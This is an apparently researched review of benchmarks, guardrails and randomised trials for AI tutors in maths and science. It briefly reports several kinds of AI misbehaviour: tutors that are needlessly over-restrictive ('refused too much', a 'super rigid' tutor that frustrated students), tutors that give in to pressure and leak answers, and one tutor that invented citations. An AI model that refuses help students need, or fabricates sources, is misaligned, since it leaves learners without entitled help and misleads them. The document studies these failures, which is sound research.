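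Macina and colleagues score a tutor by its win rate, which is how often the reward model prefers the tutor's replies to those of human teachers. The table shows five of the eight models they tested.

| Model | Problems solved | Win rate, short prompt | Win rate, detailed teaching prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 60% | 64% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 94% | 64% | 68% |
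| Qwen2.5-Math (7B) | 88% | 6% | 7% |
| SocraticLM, built on Qwen2.5-Math | 73% | 39% | 39% |

The researchers conclude that there is a trade-off between solving and teaching. The clearest support is in the last two rows, where tutoring training raised Qwen2.5-Math's win rate from 6% to 39% but cut the share of problems it could solve from 88% to 73%. Across models, though, the evidence for a trade-off is weak. LearnLM was the best solver and tied for the highest win rate with the short prompt. The correlation between solving and that win rate is about −0.06 over all eight models, and +0.33 without Qwen2.5-Math. It would be safer to conclude that skill at solving problems doesn't guarantee skill at teaching.

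Llama 3.2's score gives reason to doubt the reward model. This very small model failed to solve 40% of the problems, and when a conversation contained a student's wrong answer, it reached the right one only 13% of the time. Yet it matched LearnLM's win rate and beat the human teachers. The reward model seems to have given it a lot of credit for sounding like a tutor. The two models differed more clearly in longer conversations, where Llama's win rate fell to 45% while LearnLM's stayed at 66%.

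The project's public leaderboard, *A Benchmark for Measuring Open-ended Pedagogical Capabilities of LLM Tutors*, lets readers sort models by each of nine scores. That is more useful than one overall ranking, which would hide cases like Llama's.

### A separate checklist for every student

A reward model's score doesn't show what was wrong with a reply. *TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a separate checklist, written by experts, for each of its 1,490 test items. The items cover high-school biology, chemistry, physics, statistics, calculus and computer science, and 828 include an image, such as a photo of a student's handwritten work. In each, the model must adapt an explanation to a student's confusion, assess a student's solution or give a hint.

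The checklists contain 15,220 criteria in total, with 3 to 39 in each. They cover details that no general rubric could check. In one item, a student misunderstands how temperature affects the colour of an arctic fox's fur, and the criteria require the reply to correct this and point the student towards other causes, such as day length.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, decides whether the reply meets each criterion. Important criteria have a weight of 5 and the others a weight of 1. A serious fault, such as revealing the answer when the student needed only a hint, has a weight of −5. The score is

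score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total of the positive weights

A hypothetical checklist for the algebra student gives 5 points for finding the mistake, 5 for asking a useful question, 1 for an encouraging tone, 1 for clear notation and −5 for revealing the answer. A reply that finds the mistake, asks a useful question and sounds encouraging, but lacks clear notation, scores 11 out of 12, or 92%. If it also reveals the answer, which is a serious fault, it still scores 6 out of 12, or 50%.

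Gemini 2.5 Pro led at launch with 55.7%. Scale Labs' *TutorBench* leaderboard has since added newer models.

| Model | Score | In the 2025 paper? |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 68.6% | No |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 56.6% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.7% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 55.3% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (highest thinking setting) | 53.7% | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.5% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.0% | No |
| GPT-4o | 36.1% | Yes |

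The margin of error is about one percentage point. Apart from Muse Spark, newer models score little higher than the best models of 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores below Gemini 2.5 Pro. Muse Spark leads by 12 points, which may be because it is a much better tutor or because its developer trained it on similar checklists. The leaderboard has no scores for the leading models of late 2026.

The strongest model scored 56% at launch on a benchmark from which the researchers had deliberately removed the easier items. They tried each candidate item on five models and kept it only if at least three scored below 50%. The score therefore describes performance on unusually hard cases, and the same model would presumably do better with ordinary students. This makes it misleading to conclude, as Scale Labs did, that even the strongest model failed nearly half of the essential criteria for tutoring.

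A more serious problem is that TutorBench scores only one reply, so it penalizes a tutor for giving part of an explanation and then asking the student a question. OpenAI's study mode lost marks this way. GPT-5 scored 46.9% with study mode and 55.3% without it, though some of the lost marks were deserved. In one case, study mode praised a solution that contained an error. Srinivasa and colleagues acknowledge the problem with scoring a single reply and kept study mode out of their main ranking. Under England's standards for AI in schools, tutors should begin in much the same way as study mode did, by giving a partial step and asking for the student's input. Training a tutor to do well on TutorBench could easily make it worse at meeting those standards.

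### Knowing about teaching and doing it

Some benchmarks test a model's knowledge of teaching. For example, a model might have to identify which of four described replies to a student is an example of scaffolding. A model could answer correctly and still write out the whole solution when a real student asks for help.

Other tests measure individual skills that a tutor needs. Besides its arena, Google's team had models rewrite articles for different school grades, mark 2,000 short answers from schools in Ghana and spot mistakes in maths conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the intended reading level by an average of one grade, and agreed with the experts' marks 84% of the time. A tutor also has to know when to use these skills. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *From Solver to Tutor* that leading models did well on maths tasks with checkable answers but struggled to apply principles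 such as questioning, feedback and setting a suitable challenge.

There is good evidence that models can teach better than they do by default. GPT-4o's win rate on MathTutorBench rose from 50% to 82% when the prompt included general tutoring advice, such as asking guiding questions and not overwhelming the student. The advice contained nothing about the problems themselves.

*TutorMoments* (2026), from the American research institute Ai2, tests the decision about when to help. Experienced teachers read 462 transcripts of real maths tutoring with American children in grades 2 to 7. They marked moments when the tutor had to choose between making the problem easier and pushing the child to think harder. The benchmark stops the transcript at one of these moments, and a model takes over as tutor for five turns with a simulated student. Another model then judges whether the AI tutor did what most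 of the teachers thought the moment called for.

This avoids a weakness of simpler rubrics, which reward the same behaviour in every situation. A tutor that always gives a hint will do well when a student needs support and badly when the student needs a challenge. Ai2 tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models tended to help too much when the prompt told them only to use what they knew about good tutoring. Explaining the choice between support and challenge in the prompt improved every model's scores but still left large differences between models. Even then, the models mostly challenged students by asking them to explain an answer, while human tutors used more varied methods and more often stepped back to let the child work.

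The human tutors in the transcripts gave support in 46% of the cases that needed it and a challenge in only 18% of the cases that needed one. With the more detailed prompt, the models scored higher than the tutors. Ai2 warns that this doesn't show that models are better tutors than people, because the teachers were looking for moments when the tutoring could have gone better, which biases the benchmark against the human tutors.

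### Whether raters and model judges agree

A teaching score means little if careful raters disagree on it. MRBench's annotators agreed reasonably well, with a kappa of 0.71 on the 40 conversations that two of them labelled independently. But all four had postgraduate degrees in computer science, and the researchers didn't require teaching experience, arguing that the annotators could judge the replies as a student would. Google's results cast doubt on this argument, since the people who played students often preferred different tutors than the expert reviewers did.

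TutorBench's figures look better than MRBench's but probably aren't. On 250 items, the human experts agreed with each other 75% of the time about whether a reply met a criterion, and the model judge agreed with them 78% of the time. If raters pass about half of the criteria, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time. On that assumption, 75% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only 0.50, and 78% to 0.56. The judge was about as reliable as a typical expert, but the experts themselves often disagreed. Compared with the majority vote of three experts, the judge had an F1 score of about 0.82, while the best single expert reached 0.91. (F1 counts both missed and false passes, and 1 is perfect.)

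Model judges do much worse when the criteria are broad. Maurya and colleagues had two small open-weight models, Prometheus 2 and Llama 3.1 (8B), apply the MRBench rubric. Their scores correlated negatively with the human labels on most dimensions. For replies from GPT-4 and the largest Llama, the correlation was usually close to zero, so the judges were nearly useless for comparing good tutors.

Some of the other correlations are suspiciously strong. For Phi-3's replies, the Llama judge's labels for revealing the answer had a correlation of −0.77 with the human labels, whereas random labels would have a correlation of about 0. One possible explanation is that the instructions used 1 for "yes" and 3 for "no", while the judge may have treated higher numbers as better. If so, it assessed the replies fairly well but reversed the labels, and a clearer prompt might have fixed part of the problem.

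The 2025 shared task at BEA, a workshop on language technology for education, was a competition to build better automatic graders using MRBench. More than 50 teams tried to predict the human labels for mistake identification, mistake location, guidance and actionability. The best systems scored about 72 out of 100 for mistake identification and 58 for guidance, on a version of F1 that gives equal weight to the three possible labels for each criterion. Judging the quality of a hint appears to be much harder than judging whether the tutor has spotted an error.

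In a further contest, the teams had to identify which of nine tutors, human or machine, had written each reply. The best system scored 97. Each tutor evidently has a recognisable style, so an automatic grader could learn which tutors usually get good labels rather than what good guidance looks like. Such a grader would look accurate on familiar tutors but not on a new one.

Relying on one model for several jobs creates similar problems. In *From Solver to Tutor*, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote most of the teaching material behind the test conversations and also judged the replies. Each tutor had to beat a reference reply written by a language model. Human checkers removed 7.6% of the conversation plans as flawed, but a tutor could still lose marks for a good approach that Gemini wouldn't have produced. Google's test of whether tutors spot mistakes has the same weakness. Its judge was originally GPT-4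 Turbo, but Google's team replaced it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which then came first on the test.

A sensible precaution is to have teachers mark a sample of replies from each new tutor and compare their marks with the judge's. The check has to cover every type of tutor, because a judge that agrees with teachers about short, blunt replies may be wrong about long, friendly ones.

### Whether high scores predict learning

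Most of this evidence comes from maths. MRBench, MathTutorBench, TutorMoments and *From Solver to Tutor* cover only maths, and TutorBench covers only sciences, maths and computing. MRBench and MathTutorBench also share much of their data. MathTutorBench's reward model was trained on MRBench's labels and on MathDial, and its test pairs came from Bridge. Good results on both are therefore weaker evidence of a tutor's quality than good results on two independent benchmarks would be.

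A maths problem usually has one short answer, so it's easy to see whether the tutor gave it away. A history essay has no such answer, but a tutor can still damage the exercise by suggesting the argument, the structure or a good opening sentence. A rubric written for equations would miss all three. Google's scenarios include English, history and the arts, but they depend on expensive human reviewers.

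Even a perfect score in every subject would measure only the tutor's teaching, and some students will ignore good questions. The LearnLM team says it is unclear how well its rubric results translate into learning. Macina and colleagues present their benchmark as a way to choose models to study with real students. None of these projects has shown that students learn more from higher-scoring tutors.

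Researchers could test whether a benchmark predicts learning by randomly assigning students to several tutors with very different scores, then giving all the students the same exam a few weeks later without a tutor. They would check whether the students' exam results rank the tutors in the same order as the benchmark. Two tutors would be too few because the orders would match by luck half the time, whereas four tutors can be ranked in 24 ways, which lowers that chance to about 4%. The study would need many students, since the differences between tutors may be small, but schools could then learn which benchmark scores are useful.

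## How students respond to guided tutoring

Most teaching benchmarks score only the tutor's half of a conversation, but a hint works only if the student uses it. In June 2026, Neagu, Wong and colleagues at Imperial College London scored the student's half as well. Their paper, *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, analyses nine datasets. It reports a total of 9,490 chats, although the counts for the separate datasets add up to 9,098.

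GPT-5-mini read each exchange, along with the chat so far, and gave it two marks from 1 to 5. The scaffolding mark rises if the tutor withholds the answer, addresses the student's particular mistake, asks a guiding question, keeps the hint small and stays on topic. The other mark, x, rises as the student takes control of the conversation. The researchers averaged x over each chat and converted it into a score for student uptake:

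uptake = (3 − x) / 2

Suppose the tutor asks, "What could you do to both sides to get rid of the 5?" These invented replies show roughly how the scale works.

| Student's reply | x | Uptake |
|---|---|---|
| "Subtract 5" | 1 | +1 |
| "Subtract 5. So I'd add if it was 3x − 5?" | 2 | +0.5 |
| "Maybe subtract something, but can't I just try numbers?" | 3 | 0 |
| "What does 3x mean?" | 4 | −0.5 |
| "Stop asking and tell me x" | 5 | −1 |

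"I don't know" also scores +1, because the student hasn't tried to change direction. "What does 3x mean?" scores −0.5, though it may be the most useful question the student could ask. Uptake therefore measures who directs the conversation, but not whether the student is doing the thinking.

The next table gives the average scores. The first four datasets are the kind researchers use to build and test tutors. The next three come from deployed chatbots instructed to scaffold, and the last two from chatbots without such instructions.

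| Dataset | Who took part | Scaffolding | Uptake | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathDial | Human tutors, simulated students | 3.70 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| MathTutorBench | Human tutors, real and simulated students | 3.97 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| QATD2k | Human tutors, schoolchildren | 3.02 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| PATS | Language models in both roles | 3.60 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| CoMTA | Chatbot, school-level maths students | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
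| RECIPE4U | Chatbot, university students | 2.43 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| StemChat | Chatbot, university students | 2.86 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| StudyChat | Chatbot, university students | 1.67 | −0.02 | 0.32 |
| MathsChat | Chatbot, university students | 1.41 | −0.07 | 0.19 |

Neagu and colleagues conclude that benchmarks assume a willing student, which real deployments often lack. That seems right, but simulation alone can't explain the gap, because the real children in QATD2k followed their human tutors as readily as MathDial's simulated students did. CoMTA, from Khan Academy, also comes close to the benchmarks, though it is a selection of good examples. All the low scores come from university students using chatbots, who also opened the conversation themselves, whereas the benchmark tutors began with a question about a set problem. Because the students' age, the type of tutor and the way the chat began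 all vary together, we can't tell from the data which matters most. The researchers suspect that people find it easier to ignore a chatbot because they don't risk seeming rude or incapable.

### What the correlations can show

The last column of the table is the rank correlation between scaffolding and uptake, which would be 1 if chats with more scaffolding always had more uptake and 0 if the two were unrelated. When the researchers pooled the chats in each group, it was 0.35 for the chatbots with scaffolding instructions, 0.31 for those without and 0.02 for the benchmarks. The benchmark figure was bound to be low because nearly every student there followed the tutor, so uptake varied little.

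Neagu and colleagues call the link negligible. "Modest" would be fairer for the deployed chatbots, where the correlation is 0.35, though that accounts for only about 12% of the variation in ranks. The correlation also doesn't show that better hints cause more uptake, because a student's response can affect the tutor's scaffolding score. In one StemChat conversation, the chatbot kept guiding until the student demanded the answer, and then gave it. The student's refusal of guidance lowered the chatbot's score.

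The uptake scores are also rough. Two people reviewed 282 chats and agreed with GPT-5-mini's scores 78.9% of the time on average. They saw the scores before deciding, which made the test lenient, yet they agreed with each other only moderately (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement with the model fell to 56.8% for chats with an average x of about 2, where a student follows the tutor and adds something. Many benchmark chats are near that level. However, confusing a 1 with a 2 changes uptake by only 0.5 and leaves it positive, so better scoring would probably still show a gap between the benchmarks and the chatbots without scaffolding.

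### Avoiding work or pursuing another goal

One explanation for low uptake is that students are avoiding work. Users of older tutoring software did this by clicking through to the last hint or guessing systematically, which researchers called "gaming the system". *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) cites a 2004 study by Ryan Baker and colleagues in which students who extracted answers learned substantially less. That fits the avoidance explanation, but struggling students might extract more answers and also learn less for other reasons.

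Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026), in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, cite one study that classed 72% of help-seeking in tutoring software as unproductive and another in which 94% of students gamed the system. The second figure doesn't measure how much of their time students spent gaming. They also cite Murray and VanLehn (2005), who found that a little friction significantly reduced unproductive requests.

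Kobler and colleagues then looked for similar behaviour in 500 real conversations with AI tools in university courses. A language model identified each attempt at scaffolding and classified the student's response. The resistance score was

resistance = (demands for a direct answer + 0.5 × times the student ignored the guidance) / attempts at scaffolding

The same biochemistry students used one chatbot in the first half of a semester and another in the second half. The first asked questions but gave answers when pressed, and its resistance score was 0.16. The second had stricter instructions to reply only with guiding questions until students showed understanding, and its score was 0.33. The stricter instructions may have caused the increase, but the timing may also have contributed. The second chatbot was used later in the semester, with 59.7% of its use in a single exam week, and students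 revising for an exam may have less patience with any tutor.

Neagu and colleagues prefer a second explanation, that a student who skips guidance may be making a sensible choice. A student who has worked on a problem for hours may need to see the solution, while another may only want to check a finished answer. Someone who ignores the tutor's question to ask about an unfamiliar symbol may want just enough help to carry on alone.

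The best evidence on why students choose hints or solutions comes from a programming course that offered both. In *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants*, Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025) gave 885 students three short tasks and a chatbot that offered hints without code. After starting a chat, students could press a "See Solution" button, which the course openly allowed. Half never pressed it, and 14% used it on all three tasks.

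Students' explanations support both readings. Some admitted to laziness or blamed the deadline. Others said they were stuck, wanted to work backwards from a solution, or were curious whether the chatbot's code matched their own. Students who used the button on every task averaged 66 in supervised exams, compared with 73 for those who never used it. Relying on solutions may have held them back, or weaker students may have needed more help.

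Two details support the more charitable reading. About 39% of students used the button on the first task and 38% on the third, but only 17% on the second, and a fixed habit of avoiding work would probably have produced more even figures. The chatbot that wrote the hints couldn't see the problem, whereas the model behind the button could, so some students may have pressed it because the hints were poor.

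A developer can't tell these cases apart from the request alone, but recording what the student does next would help. A student who reads the solution and then solves a similar problem without help has probably used it well.

### When guidance gets in the way

Students can also resist a tutor that withholds too much. Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, randomly assigned students in an introductory Python course to one of four tutors built on GPT-4o and analysed data from 132 of the students. Two tutors could only ask guiding questions, while the other two gave brief explanations. None was supposed to write the complete solution. Within each pair, only one tutor could see the problem and the student's code.

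| Tutor | Helped me finish (1–5) | Messages per problem | Used another chatbot | Fully explained the bug afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains, sees the work | 4.27 | 4.1 | 9–15% | 67% |
| Explains, can't see the work | 4.16 | 4.7 | 9–15% | 61% |
| Only asks, sees the work | 3.53 | 5.1 | 23% | 48% |
| Only asks, can't see the work | 4.12 | 11.1 | 9–15% | 50% |

Students gave the lowest rating to the tutor that could see their work but only asked questions about it. One student called it "super rigid". Perhaps withholding help is more annoying when the tutor can clearly see what is wrong. The differences in ratings and number of messages were statistically significant.

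The other two differences could be due to chance. The 23% who turned to another chatbot were only seven students, and the comprehension question was asked immediately after the exercise and covered only one bug. Still, the students who received only questions were frustrated and showed no sign of understanding more. The two groups that received explanations did better on average, the opposite of what a developer of a strict tutor would hope for.

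### Keeping guidance steady under pressure

A well-chosen teaching approach fails if the tutor abandons it when a student keeps asking or pleads for the answer. The SafeTutors benchmark found more failures in long conversations, although its counting method inflated the increase. Developers have responded by checking replies before students see them and by training models not to give in.

*Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (Kadir, 2026) tested a check of the first kind. Before each reply, a program sets the type of help the tutor may give, such as a question about the next step. The language model then writes a draft, and the program checks it for the answer or a decisive calculation. If the draft fails, the student gets a stock reply instead. Students can't unlock a worked answer by claiming to have permission, because the program checks a separate record.

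Kadir ran the check on 599 drafts from Gemini 3.5. A panel of three language-model judges, all also Gemini models, flagged leaks by majority vote in 181 of the original drafts and in none after the strictest check. But that check replaced 581 drafts, including at least 400 of the 418 that the panel had passed. The average helpfulness score fell from 1.92 to 1.30 on a scale from 1 to 2. An older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, leaked in only 19 replies with a tutoring prompt and no check, and its helpfulness score was 1.90.

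A second test used 480 conversations about 40 new problems and gave the tutor more freedom. Leaks fell from 42 to 8, and helpfulness fell by 0.19. Three human raters who read some of the replies also found fewer leaks, but they rated helpfulness 0.53 to 0.75 points lower out of 5. They also found many leaks that the panel had missed, so some of the replies that the strict check seemed to block needlessly may have contained leaks.

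Pisan tried to reduce this problem by counting needless interference as a failure. His tutor, built for two university courses on data structures, has eight levels of help, from encouragement to a complete program. On each turn, ordinary code sets the highest level allowed, using records of what the student has mastered. The student's messages are not an input to this code, so pleading cannot change the limit. A filter removes forbidden program code, and a second language model checks risky drafts and can send them back for revision.

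In the first test with scripted students, the checker sent back 43% of replies to honest requests for help. It was often right to do so, because the limit on help was too strict. The system gave strong students little help, to make them work harder, so those with a bug couldn't get a useful hint. Pisan raised the limit for students who were debugging. He also fixed an instruction to base claims on course materials, which had led the tutor to invent citations.

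By the final test, the checker sent back no replies to honest requests, and the tutor stayed within its limits on every turn under pressure. But each test had only about two dozen turns, and Pisan had adjusted the system using the same scripted students. Even if all 24 turns had been honest requests, sending back none of the replies would be consistent with a true rate of about 12%. Real students will also word their requests in ways the scripts didn't anticipate.

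### Training for steadiness

A developer can instead try to make the model itself more resistant. In *Mitigating Scaffolding Collapse in Socratic Tutors via Representation Alignment*, Shao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on pairs of replies to the same conversation. In each pair, one reply kept guiding the student, while the other failed in a specific way, such as leaking the answer or ignoring a misconception. Training made the guiding reply more likely, with extra weight on conversations where the failure came early.

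The researchers had noticed that the model's internal calculations began to resemble those behind a failed reply before the tutor visibly gave in. They therefore added a penalty based on the gap between the internal patterns for the good and bad replies:

penalty = (gap before this training − gap now)², if the gap has shrunk; otherwise 0

The penalty discourages the model from representing the two kinds of reply too similarly while it learns to prefer one of them. Another language model then played a student who repeatedly asked for the answer for up to 16 turns. The table shows the results on 100 maths problems. "Refused too much" is the share of conversations in which a model judge found the tutor excessively defensive.

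| Method | Gave in | Average turn when it gave in | Refused too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring prompt | 68% | 7.1 | 6% |
| Filter that rewrites bad drafts | 45% | 6.6 | 10% |
| Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' reinforcement learning | 42% | 7.1 | 3% |
| Shao and colleagues' training | 32% | 9.4 | 2% |

The new training did best on all three measures, and the pattern was similar in four other subjects. The filter reduced failures but was more likely than the prompt alone to refuse too much. The best tutor still gave in to nearly a third of these persistent students.

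The 2% figure doesn't show that the tutor helps students who need an answer. In every test conversation, a simulated student tried to extract the solution, and revealing it counted as a failure however long the student had been stuck. But under the tutoring scheme Sonkar and colleagues used, a student who has made several real attempts should get the solution. Pisan's tutor can't give it unless a teacher has turned that option on. A fairer test would also include students who have tried and failed, and would count it as an error if the tutor left one of them without an explanation.

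## Effects on learning in trials with students

A tutor that keeps refusing to give a student the answer is useful only if the student then learns more. Researchers have to test students when the tutor is unavailable and compare their results with those of students who used a different tutor or none. A trial that compares two AI tutors can show whether differences in how they teach affect learning. If a trial compares a tutor with no tutor, the result also depends on how often students use it, how accurate it is and what their teachers do with it.

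### GPT-4 with and without guardrails

The closest test of pedagogical alignment so far took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11, with nearly 1,000 students, to three groups (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024).

Each class had four 90-minute maths sessions. In each one, the teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked through practice problems, and then they took a closed-book exam on very similar problems. The three groups differed only in what they could use during practice. One had its books and notes, and the other two also had laptops with a chatbot built on GPT-4.

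The plain chatbot, GPT Base, had instructions to tutor the student through the problem and follow the student's instructions carefully. GPT Tutor had instructions to ask for the student's work before helping, start by giving as little information as possible, and never give the full solution. Its prompt also contained the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

The table shows the average scores. The figures for the two chatbots add their estimated effects to the average of the group without AI.

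| Group | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

Students with GPT Base scored higher in practice but 17% lower on the exam than students without AI, a loss of about 0.2 standard deviations. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but made almost no difference to exam scores. The 95% interval for its effect on the exam runs from about −3 to +2 percentage points, so a large benefit is unlikely.

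Students with GPT Tutor scored 5 points (about 0.18 standard deviations) higher on the exam than those with GPT Base. Bastani and colleagues compared each chatbot only with the group without AI, but judging by their standard errors, the gap between the two chatbots is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. The guardrails seem to have prevented harm, though students would have done about as well with only their books and notes.

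Practice scores rose a lot without any gain on the exam. GPT Tutor's hints could include the next step, and it told students whether their answers were right, so a student could get through a problem by following one hint after another. Students with GPT Tutor mistakenly believed they had done significantly better on the exam, and those with GPT Base didn't realise they had done worse.

The trial also changed two things at once, because GPT Tutor both withheld solutions and had the correct ones to work from. When the researchers asked GPT Base for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. Its mistakes may have misled students, who might have learned more from an accurate chatbot that gave answers just as freely.

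To check whether GPT Base's mistakes had misled students, the researchers used the pairing of practice and exam problems. Misled students should have done especially badly on exam problems whose practice versions GPT Base often got wrong. Its reasoning errors had no clear effect of this kind, and the researchers concluded that students were mostly copying answers. The chat logs fit this explanation. The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", while students with GPT Tutor increasingly asked for help or tried the problem themselves.

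That explanation is probably right, but the estimates are imprecise. For a problem that GPT Base always answered correctly, the estimated harm is 3.5 points, with a margin of error of about 5, so the trial can't show that a fully accurate chatbot would have done harm. This uncertainty matters more now because current models rarely get school maths wrong. Students get better solutions to study, but they can also copy them with less risk of a wrong answer.

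The exam also came right after practice. In the earlier experiments on mixed practice, the benefit of working harder appeared only a week later. A delayed exam might therefore have shown better results for GPT Tutor, or it might equally have shown no difference.

### When freer help did better

Holding help back doesn't always improve learning. In *AI tutoring enhances student learning without crowding out reading effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study economics textbook material for an exam with rewards for good results. One group had only the text, another could use a GPT-4 tutor throughout, and a third could use the tutor only after reading alone.

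Access to the tutor raised exam scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to read first, which surprised the researchers. If the 0.23 is an average over two groups of equal size, unrestricted access raised scores by about 0.34 standard deviations and restricted access by about 0.13.

This is some evidence against rules that require students to do something alone before they get help, such as those in England's standards. But reading a chapter is different from attempting a problem, and the students who had to wait also had less time with the tutor. The two versions differed in when students could use the tutor, not in how it replied, so the experiment provides no evidence about hints and solutions.

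Complete solutions can also help students learn. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 learners maths problems with worked solutions written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Learners who had ChatGPT's solutions gained 17%, compared with 1.85% for those with no help. The difference in gains between the ChatGPT and human tutor groups was not statistically significant.

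Differences in the students' help and incentives may explain why this result seems to contradict the Turkish one, in which a chatbot that gave out solutions left students worse off. The learners in this experiment got fixed help prepared for the lesson, while the Turkish students could ask for an answer to every problem and their practice scores counted toward their grade. Worked solutions may help students who study them but harm those who use them to finish the exercise.

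### AI tutors against classes and human tutors

Some of the best-known trials compare an AI tutor with human teaching. In autumn 2023, Greg Kestin and colleagues taught 194 Harvard undergraduates two physics topics, surface tension and fluid flow. Each student learned one topic from an AI tutor at home and the other in the course's usual active-learning class.

Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, reported that students gained more than twice as much from the tutor as from the class, on tests taken straight after the lesson. With the tutor, students also learned in less time and reported more engagement and motivation, according to the review of earlier work in *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning*. The class was a demanding comparison, since the course was already "very, very well taught", as Kelly Miller, one of the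 researchers, told Harvard (2024).

The researchers designed the tutor around good teaching practice. *AI tutoring vs. active learning in physics* (2025), a blog post by an economics lecturer, quotes a description of its prompts as rich in lesson content and based on research in education and psychology. But none of the students learned the topics from plain ChatGPT, so the trial can't show how much those design choices mattered. Part of the gain might come simply from letting students work at their own pace, which a class can't do.

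Two lessons with Harvard students are also a narrow basis for a general claim. The researchers recommend such tutors mainly for introducing difficult material, so that teachers can spend class time on harder problems and group work. Kestin said in an interview quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes that the paper's title was not meant to suggest replacing teachers or classes.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a British trial that compared an AI tutor with expert human tutors. The trial involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools and ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025. The pupils were already using Eedi's maths platform for an hour a week.

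When pupils got the first question in a topic wrong, the platform showed 91 of them a pre-written hint specific to their mistake and gave the other 74 an online chat with a tutor. For each chat, the platform randomly chose either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. LearnLM received the question, the pupil's answer and an explanation of the likely misconception, along with instructions to be brief and Socratic and to guide the pupil towards the mistake without revealing the answer.

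The next table gives the success rates after each kind of support, adjusted for the pupils' earlier performance. A pupil counted as succeeding on the topic if they answered at least one question correctly after the support.

| Support | Same question again | Any question on the topic | First question on the next topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
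| LearnLM with a supervisor | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

The last column is the most interesting because pupils had to answer a new question without help. LearnLM's advantage over the human tutors was 5.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +12.4). LearnLM probably did better (the researchers put the probability at 93.6%), but the true difference could be large, tiny or slightly negative. The comparison uses 328 answers after LearnLM sessions and 376 after sessions with human tutors.

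The new question was only a modest test of transfer, because each topic built on the one before and the researchers counted only pupils who reached the next topic on the same day. Pupils also switched between LearnLM and human tutors from one session to the next, so the trial couldn't measure the effect of a term with either.

The comparison with written hints is less certain than it looks. If a pupil cancelled a chat before the first message arrived, the researchers counted it as a written hint, which probably favoured tutoring by moving some of the less willing pupils into the hint group. The platform also assigned each pupil to either hints or tutoring, but the analysis seems to treat a pupil's repeated answers as independent, which would make tutoring's lead look more precise than it is. Still, the 26-point lead on the same question is too large for these choices to explain.

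The results also reflect the work of both LearnLM and the human tutors who supervised it. The tutors sent 74.4% of its 3,617 drafts unchanged, or 76.4% counting those in which they changed only one or two characters, usually an emoji. They found only five factual errors and nothing harmful. But they rewrote about a quarter of the drafts, and 44.3% of those edits changed the pace of the conversation, typically to let a pupil move on after a right answer.

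In one case, a pupil chose the correct option and LearnLM asked why it was right. The supervisor deleted the question and explained the step instead. All five tutors the researchers interviewed described this problem, and one said that frustrated pupils "lost complete interest in the question". Without supervision, LearnLM might have asked more good questions but also lost more pupils' interest.

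The tutors admired LearnLM's questioning, and three of the five said they had picked up new teaching ideas from it. If they used those ideas when working alone, the trial would have understated LearnLM's advantage, but this is speculative. The idea that the questioning caused the better results on the next topic is also speculative, because no pupil used an AI tutor that taught in another way.

Google built the model, Eedi runs the platform, and the two organisations designed the trial and analysed the results. Random assignment makes it harder for developers to exaggerate their product's benefits, but they still choose which outcomes to measure and how to describe a difference that might be zero. The paper calls the trial exploratory.

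Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026) registers a plan for a larger trial that could settle some of these questions, with 1,200 pupils at ten UK schools. Each pupil would keep the same kind of support from April to June 2026. The main outcome is a standardised maths test from another company. The registration was last updated in April and has no results.

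The plan has four groups: standard written support, human tutors, and two versions of a supervised AI tutor, only one of which is given the pupil's history. None of the pupils would use an unsupervised AI tutor, so the trial won't show whether the tutor works without supervision, which is the question that matters most for cost. Eedi Labs gave priority to comparing the two AI versions, and expected only a 58.6% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between them.

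### Access, use and the teacher's part

Students in the trials so far had a set time and place to use the tutor, but in ordinary school life many don't use it. In *One Click Away*, Philip Oreopoulos and Nina Low (2026) ran a randomised trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Khan Academy's practice software produced small gains with or without its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which students seldom used. Adak and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that long-term access to Khanmigo doesn't automatically lead to much tutoring.

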